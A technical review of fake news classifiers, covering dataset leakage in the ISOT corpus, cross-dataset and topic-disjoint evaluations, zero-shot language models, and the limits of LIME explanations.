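*An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much broader test of 12 detectors on 10 English datasets. The datasets include political articles, celebrity gossip, COVID-19 posts and reports on the war in Syria. The researchers trained on one dataset at a time and tested on each of the others, which gave 90 pairs for most models. They also tested language models "zero-shot", with an instruction to classify the text but no labeled examples. The table shows median F1 scores.

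| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.765 | 0.520 |
| TF-IDF, support vector machine | 0.730 | 0.510 |
| TF-IDF, naive Bayes | 0.695 | 0.515 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.805 | 0.510 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.535 |
| Llama3-8B, zero-shot | 0.740 | 0.745 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.770 | 0.770 |

When moved to a different dataset, all three TF-IDF classifiers and the fine-tuned neural networks did only slightly better than guessing. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, led TF-IDF with logistic regression by 0.10 when both were tested on the dataset they were trained on, but by only 0.015 on a different one. The neural network that Bašić and colleagues tested on NELA lost its lead in much the same way.

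ISOT again gave the most extreme result. DeBERTa trained on ISOT had an F1 of 1.00 on that dataset but averaged only about 0.47 on the others. When trained on just 500 celebrity stories, half of them fake, it averaged 0.68 on the other datasets with broad subjects. This is further evidence that a dataset's size matters less than how its builders assembled it.

The benchmark can't show how much of the drop comes from topic. Dell'Oglio and colleagues treat each dataset as a separate domain, so subject, period, publisher, text length and labelling rule all change together. The meaning of the labels also changes, since two of the datasets count satire as "real". They accept this and describe their results as a measure of robustness to all these changes at once.

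The zero-shot language models did much better on unfamiliar datasets because they never trained on the confounded labels. Their scores in the two columns are nearly identical, but without training data both columns report essentially the same test, so the similarity isn't evidence that the models adapt well. The meaningful comparison is between Qwen's 0.770 and DeBERTa's 0.535 on datasets where neither had labeled examples. DeBERTa was still ahead, at 0.865, when labeled examples were available.

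When the researchers added a few labeled examples from another dataset to the instruction, Llama's median fell from 0.745 to 0.705 and Qwen's from 0.770 to 0.760. Such examples can therefore lower a language model's performance slightly, but much less than full training on that dataset lowers a classifier's.

The datasets are old and public, so the language models' original training data may have included the stories, the fact-checks or even the labels. Dell’Oglio and colleagues could not rule this out. Such exposure could give the models an advantage unrelated to recognising false writing. It is reasonable to flag a story because it is already known to be false, but this won't work for new stories.

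Results on the Facebook pages are less encouraging. That dataset isn't public, so its labels are less likely to be in a model's training data. Hoy and Koulouri found that Llama 3.2 1B scored exactly 50% there without examples. But this model has about one thirtieth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B and also scored only 53% on NELA, so its small size may explain the low score. Testing large models on articles published after their training data ends, as Dell'Oglio and colleagues propose, would help separate general ability from memory.

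## Newswire style and subject labels in the ISOT corpus

ISOT produced the most extreme results in the tests on political news. A neural network trained on it classified ISOT articles perfectly but did no better than guessing on other datasets. Verma looked for the reason in the corpus by varying the data and tests for a simple TF-IDF pipeline. The classifiers relied heavily on the writing conventions of Reuters and of the websites that the false articles came from, and deleting the most obvious clues hardly lowered their scores.

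### Where the articles came from

Ahmed, Traore and Saad collected the corpus for the University of Victoria's ISOT laboratory. They took 21,417 true articles from the Reuters website and 23,481 false ones from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. No publisher supplied both true and false articles. Most of the articles are about US politics in 2016 and 2017. Verma audited a widely used copy on Kaggle called "Fake and Real News".

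Classifiers routinely score near 99% on this corpus. *Fake news detection based on a hybrid BERT and LightGBM models* reports 99.42% accuracy for TF-IDF with a support vector machine and 99.85% for a neural network that uses BERT's word representations. *FNDEX* (Sallami and Aïmeur, 2024) reports 99.65% with RoBERTa. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports a score of 1.000 for both TF-IDF classifiers and a neural network. Like Zhou and colleagues, Verma takes such a small gap between simple and powerful models as a warning.

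For the audit, Verma joined each article's title and body, removed digits and most punctuation, and trained linear classifiers on the TF-IDF values of single words and word pairs. When Verma trained on randomly shuffled labels, the ROC-AUC fell to chance (0.497), so the high scores came from the data rather than a programming error.

### Subject labels, the agency's name and duplicates

Data leakage occurs when a dataset contains clues to the correct label that wouldn't help classify new articles. Verma measured three leaks in the ISOT corpus.

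One is the subject field, which puts each article in a category. The true and false files use entirely different category names.

| Subject label | Class | Articles | Use in the topic-disjoint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| politicsNews | true | 11,272 | training |
| worldnews | true | 10,145 | test |
| News | false | 9,050 | training |
| politics | false | 6,841 | training |
| left-news | false | 4,459 | training |
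| Government News | false | 1,570 | test |
| US_News | false | 783 | test |
| Middle-east | false | 778 | test |

A logistic regression given only the subject field reached an F1 of 1.000. A blog post, *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000*, reports the same score using the subject and date fields, and using the subject with the article text. Some researchers have overlooked this leak. *FakeSwarm* (2023) states that the subjects don't help to distinguish the classes because the categories overlap. But a classifier treats "politicsNews" and "politics" as different strings, even though both cover politics.

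The dates leak information too, because 2,926 of the false articles fall outside the period that the true ones cover. Verma therefore discarded both fields.

The agency's name also leaks the label. Reuters reports typically open with a city and "(Reuters)", and this tag appears in 99.2% of the true articles but only 0.04% of the false ones. In the blog post's text classifier, "reuters" had a weight of 17.4 towards "real", compared with 9.9 for "said". Verma removed the opening line and every other mention of the agency from both classes.

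The remaining source of leakage is duplicate articles. The corpus contains 6,251 repeated texts, of which 6,026 are in the false class. On a random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also occurred word for word in the training data, so a classifier could get them right by memorising them. The blog post reports only 211 exact duplicates, presumably because its count required the title, subject and date to match as well as the text.

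Verma measured the effect of each leak with logistic regression on a random split.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, with nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, without either | 0.9814 |

The fall from 0.9935 to 0.9814 comes from removing only two of the three leaks, because the classifier that scored 0.9935 already lacked the subject field. Verma attributes it to removing all three. The drop is only 1.21 points, but it almost triples the gap between the score and a perfect 1.000, from 0.65 to 1.86 points. Even so, 0.98 is implausibly high for a model that cannot check facts, so the classifier must have had other clues.

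### Deleting the thousand strongest words

To test whether a few words carried the remaining signal, Verma ranked the single words by the absolute value of their logistic regression weights. Verma then deleted the top words from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained them, and measured the score again.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.966 |
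| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

Verma lists the twenty words with the largest weights. The table groups them by their likely origin.

| Likely origin | Words |
|---|---|
| Newswire conventions | said, tuesday, wednesday, thursday, friday |
| Website presentation | featured, getty, image, read, video, watch |
| Informal writing | just, like |
| Possibly the subject | america, gop, hillary, minister, obama, republican, washington |

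Thirteen of these words have little to do with an article's subject. For example, "featured image" introduces a photo credit, Getty Images is a picture agency, and "read" may come from links.

The other seven could be topical, although style may account for part of their weight. "Gop" and "republican" name the same party, so a publisher's preference for one can reveal who wrote the article. "Hillary", as in Hoy and Koulouri's lists, could reflect either the subject or an informal style. "Washington" is both a place in the news and a common name for the US government.

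Verma concludes that the remaining signal is a diffuse editorial style, not a set of removable words. Other results suggest the signal is easy to find. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.933 with only 543 training articles and 0.927 with headlines alone. Reducing the vocabulary from 50,000 entries to 5,000 slightly improved the score, to 0.984.

The deletion test proves that the clues are redundant, but not that they are all stylistic. A thousand words are only about 3% of the single words in the vocabulary, and a topical confound can also be spread over many words. Almost half of the true articles are world news, while only 778 false articles have the label "Middle-east". Names of foreign countries and leaders could therefore still help to identify true articles after "said" and "wednesday" are deleted. House style dominates the strongest clues on the list, but Verma doesn't report the words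 further down. A classifier trained only on words such as "the", "which" and "however" would better show how much style contributes without topic.

### Testing on other subjects

Verma next separated the training and test articles by subject label, as the table of subjects shows. Verma trained the classifier on Reuters' US politics coverage and three categories of false articles, and tested it on Reuters' world news and the other three. Researchers have run several topic-disjoint tests like this one on misinformation data.

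The test used a passive-aggressive classifier, a linear model that changes its weights only when it gets an example wrong or nearly wrong. It scored best of the four linear models on the validation set, a part of the data held back for choosing between models. Its F1 was 0.9905 on the cleaned corpus with a random split, but fell to 0.8067 on unfamiliar subjects.

Part of this fall comes from a change in the mix of labels. On the random split, 46.1% of the test articles were false, compared with 11.9% in the topic-disjoint test. When false articles are rarer, the same error rates produce lower precision and therefore a lower F1. Verma corrected for this by using random subsets of the true test articles, sized to bring the share of false ones back to 46.1%. F1 rose to 0.9427, recovering about 14 of the 18 lost points.

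Error rates rose on the new subjects, and the changed mix of labels did not cause most of the decline in performance by itself. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of the true articles on the random split but about 5.5% on the new subjects. Its recall fell less, from 98.8% to 95.0%. The table below combines each set of error rates with each mix of labels. Three of the figures are Verma's, and the fourth, 0.973, follows from the error rates on the random split.

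| Error rates | F1 with 46.1% false articles | F1 with 11.9% false articles |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Unfamiliar subjects | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The error rates did rise, and the new mix of true and false articles greatly magnified the effect. At the original error rates, the new mix would have lowered the score by less than two points, but at the higher rates it lowered the score by almost 14. True articles outnumbered false ones by more than seven to one in this test, so wrongly flagging 5.5% of the true articles produced about 530 false alarms, compared with about 1,250 correct flags.

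The best possible cut-off for these test articles would have raised the F1 to 0.889, but a developer could find it only with labeled articles on the new subjects.

To measure lost discrimination without a cut-off, Verma used average precision, which fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. This score depends partly on the mix of labels, since a random ranking's average precision is roughly the share of false articles, although Verma treats the score as unaffected by the mix. But the mix can account for only a small part of the 5.2-point fall. When Verma trained the classifier on earlier articles and tested it on the latest fifth, average precision was still 0.9964, even though 11.3% of the test articles were false, almost the same share as in the topic-disjoint test. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix, also fell, from 0.9995 to 0.9872.

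The high score on later articles makes sense if the classifier relies on house style, because a news agency's conventions change little in a year or two. Splitting this corpus by date, which developers often recommend to make a test more realistic, would have revealed almost nothing about that reliance.

All the true articles in the topic-disjoint test still come from Reuters, so a classifier can learn the agency's style from its political reports and recognize it in its world news. This probably explains why the ROC-AUC stayed so high. The corpus has no true articles from other publishers, so it cannot support a full source-disjoint test.

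Verma also acknowledges that the subject labels reflect more than topic. They may also correspond to different sections or sub-publications and different collection periods, so the 5.2-point fall measures the combined effect of several changes.

The subject labels on the false articles may not reliably indicate topic either. The three false categories in the test contain 3,131 articles in the original files, but only about 1,300 remained after deduplication, so more than half were copies of other articles in the corpus. The low count of identical rows suggests that the copies had different subject labels. If so, whether an article went into training or testing depended on which copy was kept.

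### A stronger model with a larger loss

Verma repeated the test on the same articles and splits with DistilBERT, which can use the word order that a bag of words discards.

| Measure | TF-IDF, random split | TF-IDF, new subjects | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the validation set | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| F1 on the test set | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
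| F1 with the original mix of labels | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 1.000 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.871 |

On the random split, DistilBERT did slightly better than the TF-IDF classifier on every measure. On the new subjects, its average precision fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the TF-IDF classifier. DistilBERT caught nearly all the false articles but also flagged about 77% of Reuters' world news as false. It ranked articles much better than it labelled them, since the best possible cut-off would have raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.80.

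DistilBERT's validation score was 0.9995, even higher than on the random split, because the validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles. The score therefore did not reveal the problem, and a developer who followed the usual procedure would have chosen DistilBERT with confidence.

Neural networks can give different results each time they are trained, so Verma trained DistilBERT five times. Average precision on the new subjects varied considerably, with a mean of 0.861 and a standard deviation of 0.057. Even the best run, at 0.923, was below the TF-IDF classifier's 0.948.

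Verma concludes that the stronger model learned the publishers' style more precisely rather than how to judge truth. That fits the NELA results, where RoBERTa was much better than logistic regression at memorising publishers. However, the comparison is flawed because DistilBERT received the articles with their punctuation and digits, which Verma had largely removed for the TF-IDF classifier. Verma argues that this gave DistilBERT an advantage and so can't explain its larger loss. But punctuation is also part of house style, so it may have given DistilBERT more misleading clues. Running DistilBERT on the stripped text would show how much this mattered. The experiment also covers only one neural network with one training recipe.

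### Short claims and altered news reports

To test the classifiers outside the corpus, Verma trained them on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and applied them to 1,267 statements from LIAR, a collection of short claims rated by PolitiFact. Verma counted the ratings "pants on fire", "false" and "barely true" as false and the other three as true.

| Classifier | ROC-AUC on LIAR |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.540 |
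| TF-IDF, passive-aggressive | 0.562 |
| DistilBERT | 0.569 |

All three scores are close to chance. Labeling every statement "true" would have been right 56% of the time, more often than any of the classifiers. Unfamiliar vocabulary alone doesn't explain the failure, because every statement contained at least one word in the TF-IDF classifiers' vocabulary.

The result shows that the classifiers learned almost nothing useful for judging short political claims, but it doesn't show that a change of publisher caused the failure. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the ISOT articles, and Verma acknowledges that the test mixes the effects of length and publisher. A single quoted claim also has no photo credit or newswire opening, so it offers few of the clues the classifiers relied on.

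Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, ran a smaller test that avoids the difference in format. They reproduced a neural network that scores 99.5% on ISOT and applied it to excerpts of 100 to 300 words from true news articles published in May 2023, 100 from Reuters and 100 from the New York Times. The network classified 73% of the Reuters excerpts and 67% of the Times excerpts correctly.

Xiao and Mayer then made half of the articles in each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the house style. Accuracy on these mixed sets was 51% for Reuters and 49% for the New York Times, as one would expect from a classifier that ignores whether the facts are right. Each set contains true and false articles from the same publisher, which ISOT lacks. The test has only 100 articles per publisher, and the reported error rates for each class don't fit the accuracy figures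 well. But the accuracy on the altered articles supports Verma's explanation more directly than the LIAR test does.

Haroon also tested a classifier trained on ISOT on WELFake, another collection of full articles, and reports an accuracy of 50.1%. This result calls for more caution. An accuracy near chance is surprising because WELFake includes Reuters articles, which a classifier trained on ISOT should recognise. Some of the other figures can't be right as reported. For a classifier trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT, Haroon gives an accuracy of 50% and an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 0.006, but the average F1 can't be lower than 0.33 at that accuracy.

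### What LIME would have revealed

Verma read the classifier's weights directly and did not use LIME, so what LIME would have shown a user can only be inferred from other experiments on the same corpus. Of the twelve words in the earlier table of Hoy and Koulouri's LIME counts for ISOT, eight are also among Verma's top twenty: "Washington", "Wednesday", "Tuesday", "minister", "just", "image", "Obama" and "Hillary". A ninth, "Reuters", is missing from Verma's list only because Verma had deleted it. A user who ran LIME on a hundred or so articles would therefore probably have found the agency's name, the weekdays and the photo credits.

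LIME can show which words led to a verdict, but the user still has to recognise them as a fault. *Harnessing interpretable novel combination of GloVe embedding with deep CNN-BiLSTM neural network* describes models trained on this corpus, the best of which was 99.63% accurate. For one true article, LIME listed "Reuters", "Trover", "economy" and "stalemate" as the main reasons for the verdict. The researchers wrote that such words belong to political, financial and official settings, "which are key parts of real journalism". They took "Reuters", the strongest leak in the corpus, as evidence that the model worked.

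The choice of text also limits what LIME can reveal. Sallami and Aïmeur illustrated their fake news detector with LIME on a short invented message about a vaccine that cures all diseases, including COVID-19. The corpus ends in 2018, before COVID-19 existed. The message contains no agency name, weekday or photo credit, so an explanation of it couldn't reveal that a classifier uses those clues. Sallami and Aïmeur nevertheless present such explanations as a way for users to assess whether content is authentic.

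LIME would have missed some of the problems. It explains only the input that the classifier receives, so if a model used just titles and bodies, LIME would not have shown that the subject field alone determines every label. It also can't detect duplicates, because it never compares the test articles with the training data. And it wouldn't have shown that false alarms rise on unfamiliar subjects unless the user had already collected such articles and found the errors.

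The diffuse signal would have been the hardest to see, because LIME lists ten words by default and an average article in the cleaned corpus has about 190 words and word pairs with a TF-IDF value above zero. A user who saw "Reuters" at the top might have deleted it, retrained the classifier and considered the problem solved. *FakeSwarm* describes a similar step, removing the source information after finding that texts opening with "Reuters" were always true, and calls the result "as objective and unbiased as possible". In Verma's test, removing the agency's name lowered logistic regression's score by only half a point. Another round of LIME would probably have shown "said" and the weekdays, but the user would have had to delete words and retest many times to discover that the classifier could lose a thousand of them and still score 0.926.

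## Testing on topics the classifier has not seen

LIME and ranked weights show which words a classifier uses, but not how well it would do if those words no longer predicted the label. A topic-disjoint test measures this by comparing the classifier's score on held-out topics with its score on familiar ones.

### What the test adds to a word list

Suppose the classifier trained on the invented vaccine and football articles is tested on 1,000 articles about trade, half of them false. "Shocking" is as common in each class as before, but no article contains "vaccine". Each article therefore gets a 0.171 probability of being false, or 0.333 if it contains "shocking". The classifier labels every article true, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. LIME would not explain the failure, because the cause is the absence of "vaccine".

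The classifier still ranks trade articles slightly better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.575. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would raise accuracy to 57.5%, so part of the loss comes from a badly placed cut-off.

A word list can also make a topical confound look more damaging than it is. In *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, Przybyła (2020) collected 103,219 web pages from 205 unreliable and 18 trusted sources and gave each page its source's label. The study's bag-of-words model is a logistic regression on single words and two- and three-word sequences. In a sample article, its heavily weighted words included "Barack Obama", "Trump" and "Democrats", so an analyst would expect the model to fail on new subjects.

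To test the classifier on topics it had not seen, Przybyła used software to find 100 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, and assigned each page to the topic it matched best. Przybyła then divided the pages into five parts in three ways: at random, with each topic kept in one part, and with each source kept in one part. Each part served once as the test set while the classifier trained on the other four.

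| Classifier | Random division | Unseen topics | Unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 99.1% | 98.9% | 70.8% |
| BERT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 79.6% |
| Style features | 92.7% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Neural network averaging sentence scores | 89.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |

The bag-of-words model lost only 0.3 points on unseen topics but 28 on unseen sources. Topical words influenced its predictions, but it could classify pages almost as well without them if it had been trained on other pages from the same publishers. The topic test was also fairly mild, because politicians' names occur in many topics. A classifier could still learn a weight for "Trump" from pages on immigration when the pages comparing him with Obama were in the test set.

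### Removing every article that mentions Trump

O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues at MIT (2018) tried a stricter rule in *The Language of Fake News: Opening the Black-Box of Deep Learning Based Detectors*, keeping every article containing the word "Trump" out of training. Their false articles came from a Kaggle collection covering 244 websites that a browser extension had blacklisted, and their real ones came from the Guardian and the New York Times. All the articles appeared between October 26 and November 25, 2016, around the US presidential election.

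The team first removed text that could reveal an article's origin, such as "Share on Facebook" and "Read more", along with titles, authors' names, dates, digits and links. They also deleted duplicates, incomplete articles and words missing from an English dictionary. This left 8,999 real and 7,401 false articles, of which 4,416 mentioned Trump.

Their classifier is a convolutional neural network, which, unlike a bag of words, can use the order of neighbouring words. It works in four steps.

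1. It represents each word by 1,000 numbers from Word2Vec.
2. It applies 128 filters to every run of three words. Each filter responds strongly to certain patterns.
3. It keeps each filter's highest response in the article.
4. It multiplies these 128 responses by learned weights and converts the sums into probabilities for "fake" and "real".

To explain a prediction, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each filter's response by its weight and selected the 20 filters that mattered most. They then found the three words that had produced each response. Unlike LIME, this method needs access to the network's internal values.

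The network classified 93.5% of 4,000 randomly chosen articles on familiar topics correctly, and 87.7% of the Trump articles. Its error rate nearly doubled, from 6.5% to 12.3%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from the gap that the network had overfitted to the topics in its training data, and from the 87.7% accuracy that it had also learned patterns of language that carry over to a new topic.

Both can be true, but the second is harder to establish. O'Brien and colleagues saw a tendency to exaggerate in the word triplets that marked Trump articles as fake. Their published sample of influential words gives less clear evidence. The words for fake articles include "inflammatory" and "covert", but also "missiles" and "oil", which look topical. The words for real articles include "novelist", "inquest" and "sombre". "Sombre" is a British spelling, so it probably came from the Guardian, which supplied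 about four fifths of the real articles before cleaning.

The same two newspapers supplied the real articles for training and for the Trump test. In MIT News' *Peering under the hood of fake-news detectors*, Preslav Nakov, a researcher not involved in the work, warns that a system trained on this data might learn the style of those two newspapers. A network that recognised the Guardian's prose would do well on Trump articles even if it could not classify articles from an unfamiliar newspaper. The 87.7% is therefore evidence that the network generalises to a new subject when the publishers are known.

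The gap of 5.8 points is also an imprecise measure of topical overfitting. The two scores come from different articles, and Trump articles may be harder to classify even for a network that has trained on some of them. Training on half of the Trump articles and testing on the rest would have shown how hard they are. The paper doesn't report what share of the Trump articles were false, so readers can't tell how well guessing would have done.

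Removing the articles that mention Trump also doesn't remove the subject, since other articles about Hillary Clinton or the election stayed in training. Word2Vec probably gives the two candidates' names similar vectors, so the network could apply what it had learned about "Clinton" to "Trump". A bag-of-words model couldn't do this because it ignores words that weren't in its training data.

### Holding out whole claims

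A claim is much narrower than a topic. In *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2021) chose 90 claims about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had debunked. For each claim, they retrieved the 20 tweets most similar to it in meaning. Volunteers sorted the tweets into eight categories, and the team removed those without a clear label, leaving 1,722.

Every claim was false, so the labels describe how each tweet treats the claim. In the simplest task, a classifier had to sort tweets into those that spread misinformation, those that debunk it and others, such as questions.

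All four models use BERT. BERT_CLS and CANTM take only the tweet as input, and CANTM also learns topics as it trains. SBERT and BERT_Pair take both the tweet and the debunked claim. Jiang and colleagues tested each model with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which divides the tweets at random, and with leave-claim-out validation, which keeps all tweets about a claim in the same fold.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, leave-claim-out | Average F1, ordinary | Average F1, leave-claim-out |
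|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT_CLS | 78.9% | 64.8% | 0.771 | 0.609 |
| CANTM | 79.2% | 64.0% | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| SBERT | 80.8% | 66.2% | 0.789 | 0.613 |
| BERT_Pair | 79.7% | 63.4% | 0.787 | 0.595 |

Every model lost between 14 and 16 points of accuracy. Always answering "something else" would have been right for 45% of the tweets, so the models had still learned something useful. Their advantage was much smaller in a stricter task, where only tweets repeating the exact claim counted as misinformation. There, the four models scored 62% to 64% on unseen claims, compared with 58% for always answering "something else".

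Repeated claims inflate the ordinary score. The dataset has about 19 tweets per claim, so after a random split, the training data contains on average 14 or 15 tweets about the same claim as a given test tweet. Many probably use nearly the same words, since the team selected them for their similarity to the claim. A model can then often find the right label by matching a tweet to the most similar one in the training data, without learning how people phrase a debunking. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models had overfitted to the claims in the training set.

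The results for all eight categories support this explanation. Questions look much the same whatever their topic, and BERT_CLS's F1 for tweets that ask a question fell only from 0.715 to 0.613 on unseen claims, while its F1 for misinformation fell from 0.671 to 0.373. SBERT's F1 for questions fell further, from 0.719 to 0.451, so the pattern is not equally strong in every model.

Leaving out a claim removes both familiar subjects and near-copies from the training data, so the drop in score doesn't show how much each inflated the score on the ordinary folds. Removing only the near-copies from those folds and testing again would separate the two effects.

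### Topics, publishers and political leanings in one benchmark

*Yesterday's News* offers a broader comparison by testing the same type of model on several kinds of unfamiliar article. Verhoeven and colleagues cleaned NELA data from 2017 to 2022, which left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They replaced NELA's outlet ratings with newer ones from Media Bias/Fact Check and masked publishers' references to themselves.

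To define topics, they first used software to group articles into thousands of news events for each year. They represented each event by a TF-IDF vector and combined events with similar vectors into ten topics, an arbitrary number. They used the smallest topics as the test set.

The classifier was DeBERTa with most of its pretrained weights fixed. Verhoeven and colleagues scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive than F1 to the mix of labels:

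MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct predictions for the two classes, and FP and FN are the numbers of errors. Guessing gives 0 on average, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

| What was unfamiliar in the test | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on unfamiliar articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
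| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Smallest publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Sites rated "questionable source" | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

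The COVID-19 result is surprising because the pandemic introduced many new words. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about it much as they had written about earlier events. The test also counted any article from 2020 to 2022 with a keyword such as "mask" or "lockdown" as a COVID-19 article, so some were probably about other things.

Performance drops slightly less on unseen topics than on unseen publishers. The two test sets overlap a little more than chance predicts, but Verhoeven and colleagues consider the overlap too small to explain the similar drops. They also found that events furthest from the training data were slightly easier to classify, with odds of a correct answer up to 1.16 times as high. If unfamiliar vocabulary were the main difficulty, these events should have been the hardest.

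The loss on unseen publishers depends heavily on how many publishers the classifier trained on. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the largest publisher for each reliability rating, the average loss rose from 0.10 to 0.5, even though each training set had hundreds of thousands of articles. O'Brien and colleagues' dataset has only two real newspapers, so a classifier trained on a dataset like it is likely to do badly on a third newspaper.

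The classifier's MCC fell most, by two thirds, when it was trained only on left-leaning and centrist publishers and tested on right-leaning ones. Verhoeven and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise across political leanings, but a shortage of unreliable training examples may also have contributed, since most unreliable articles in the data come from right-leaning publishers. The researchers report that about 60% of articles overall are reliable, but in this split, the F1 scores of 0.95 for reliable and 0.58 for unreliable articles imply that at least 85% of the familiar articles were. The MCC accounts for an uneven mix when scoring a classifier, but it doesn't correct for having too few unreliable examples in training.

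### Why the losses differ

The studies use different measures, so their losses can't be ranked directly. The table lists the main design differences and includes Verma's 2026 result for TF-IDF models tested on ISOT subjects.

| Study and model | Definition of a topic | Publishers in training and test | Mix of labels in the test | Familiar topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przybyła, bag of words | Groups of related words | Shared | Unchanged | 99.1% accuracy | 98.9% |
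| O'Brien and colleagues, convolutional network | The word "Trump" | Shared | Not reported | 93.5% accuracy | 87.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, SBERT | One debunked claim | Not controlled | Unchanged | 80.8% accuracy | 66.2% |
| Verhoeven and colleagues, DeBERTa | Groups of similar events | Largely shared | Roughly unchanged | 0.46 MCC | 0.38 |
| Verma, TF-IDF | Subject labels | Reuters in both | False share fell from 46% to 12% | 1.000 average precision | 0.948 |

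A topic to hold out can be defined automatically, by a keyword, or by a claim. Automatically generated topics are easy to produce for a large collection, but the same names can appear in several of them. Holding out a keyword guarantees that the word is new to the classifier, but related articles remain in the training data. Claims are the most precise unit, but someone has to match every text to a claim.

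Przybyła's bag of words probably lost so little on new topics because the texts came from publishers that were also in its training data. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) reports a similar result for BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. Its F1 for recognising scientific writing was 0.98 on an ordinary test set and 0.99 on one that included three new topics, but the new texts came from sources already in the training data. Tweets offer fewer clues to their source because they come from many users, which may be one reason for the large losses on unseen claims. Those models were also trained on fewer than 2,000 tweets.

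A change in the mix of labels caused most of the fall in Verma's F1, so the table gives average precision instead. Its figures are for the passive-aggressive classifier; logistic regression fell almost twice as much, from 0.999 to 0.902. Cross-validation avoids the problem of a changing mix. Przybyła, and Jiang and colleagues, tested every text once under each way of dividing the data, so the mix of labels and the difficulty of the texts were the same in both scores.

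Testing on a held-out topic removes the link between topic and label, but the link can also reverse. In the invented example, a reversed link lowers accuracy to 20%, compared with 50% on the trade articles. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, built tests closer to the reversed case. They used software to assign topics, then chose texts so that the pairing of topic and label differed between training and test. For comparison, they trained the same model on a random sample of the same size.

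With DeBERTa, accuracy fell on 12 of 16 datasets, stayed the same on two and rose on two. On the rumour collections Twitter15 and Twitter16, it fell by 26 points. The largest fall was on the Tianchi dataset, from 80.7% to 35.1%. The individual figures are uncertain because some of the test sets seem to be very small. The two scores for Twitter16, for example, match 15 and 10 correct answers out of 19.

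None of the news studies reports a test in which both the topic and the publisher are new, although a classifier on a real platform will often face that combination. Verhoeven and colleagues' data would allow such a test, since for 2022 alone about 42,000 articles are in both the unseen-topic and the unseen-publisher test sets. A developer could train on articles in neither set and test on the articles in both.

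## How far a LIME audit can be trusted

A LIME audit can mislead if LIME ranks the wrong words first, or if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from an accurate ranking. Misreading is a real risk, because researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar word lists.

### Keywords as a warning and as reassurance

For *Is it Fake?*, de Wet and Marivate (2021) collected 807 articles from South African websites that journalists had identified as sources of disinformation. They added 1,614 news articles from Media Monitoring Africa, which monitors the country's press. They trained one TF-IDF logistic regression on these articles and another on a US dataset of 6,335 articles, then tested each on articles from both countries.

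| Training articles | Accuracy, same country | Accuracy, other country |
|---|---|---|
| South African | 82.4% | 60.4% |
| US | 91.9% | 55.9% |

After reading LIME explanations of individual articles, de Wet and Marivate concluded that the model relied on specific keywords and did not take enough context into account. This is correct, but a classifier that uses only word counts has no access to context, so LIME would explain its output with a list of keywords whether it worked well or badly.

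The losses of 22 and 36 points on foreign articles are better evidence of a fault. The scores for each class imply that the South African classifier caught only about 30% of the false US articles but correctly passed about 91% of the true ones. The false US articles may have lacked the words that mark false articles in the South African data, and LIME cannot show that such words are missing.

Lack of context was probably not the main problem either. De Wet and Marivate also trained LSTMs, neural networks that process words in order. The best one trained on South African data scored 84.5% on South African articles and 61.0% on US articles, hardly better than logistic regression.

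In *Explainable Misinformation Detection across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, Joshi, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on news items about COVID-19 and tested it on posts from Twitter, Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. Their training method discouraged the network from using features that differ between platforms. They showed LIME explanations of three predictions. The most important word was "coronavirus" in one and "vaccine" in another, both topic words. The paper describes the explanations as faithful and argues that they make the detector more trustworthy.

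The explanations don't support that conclusion. Both datasets in the study are about COVID-19, and one is specifically about vaccines, so neither word is a reason to believe or doubt a post. If "coronavirus" predicts the label, the likely reason is how the researchers collected the posts or who wrote them. Counting how often the word appears in true and false posts from each platform would help settle this.

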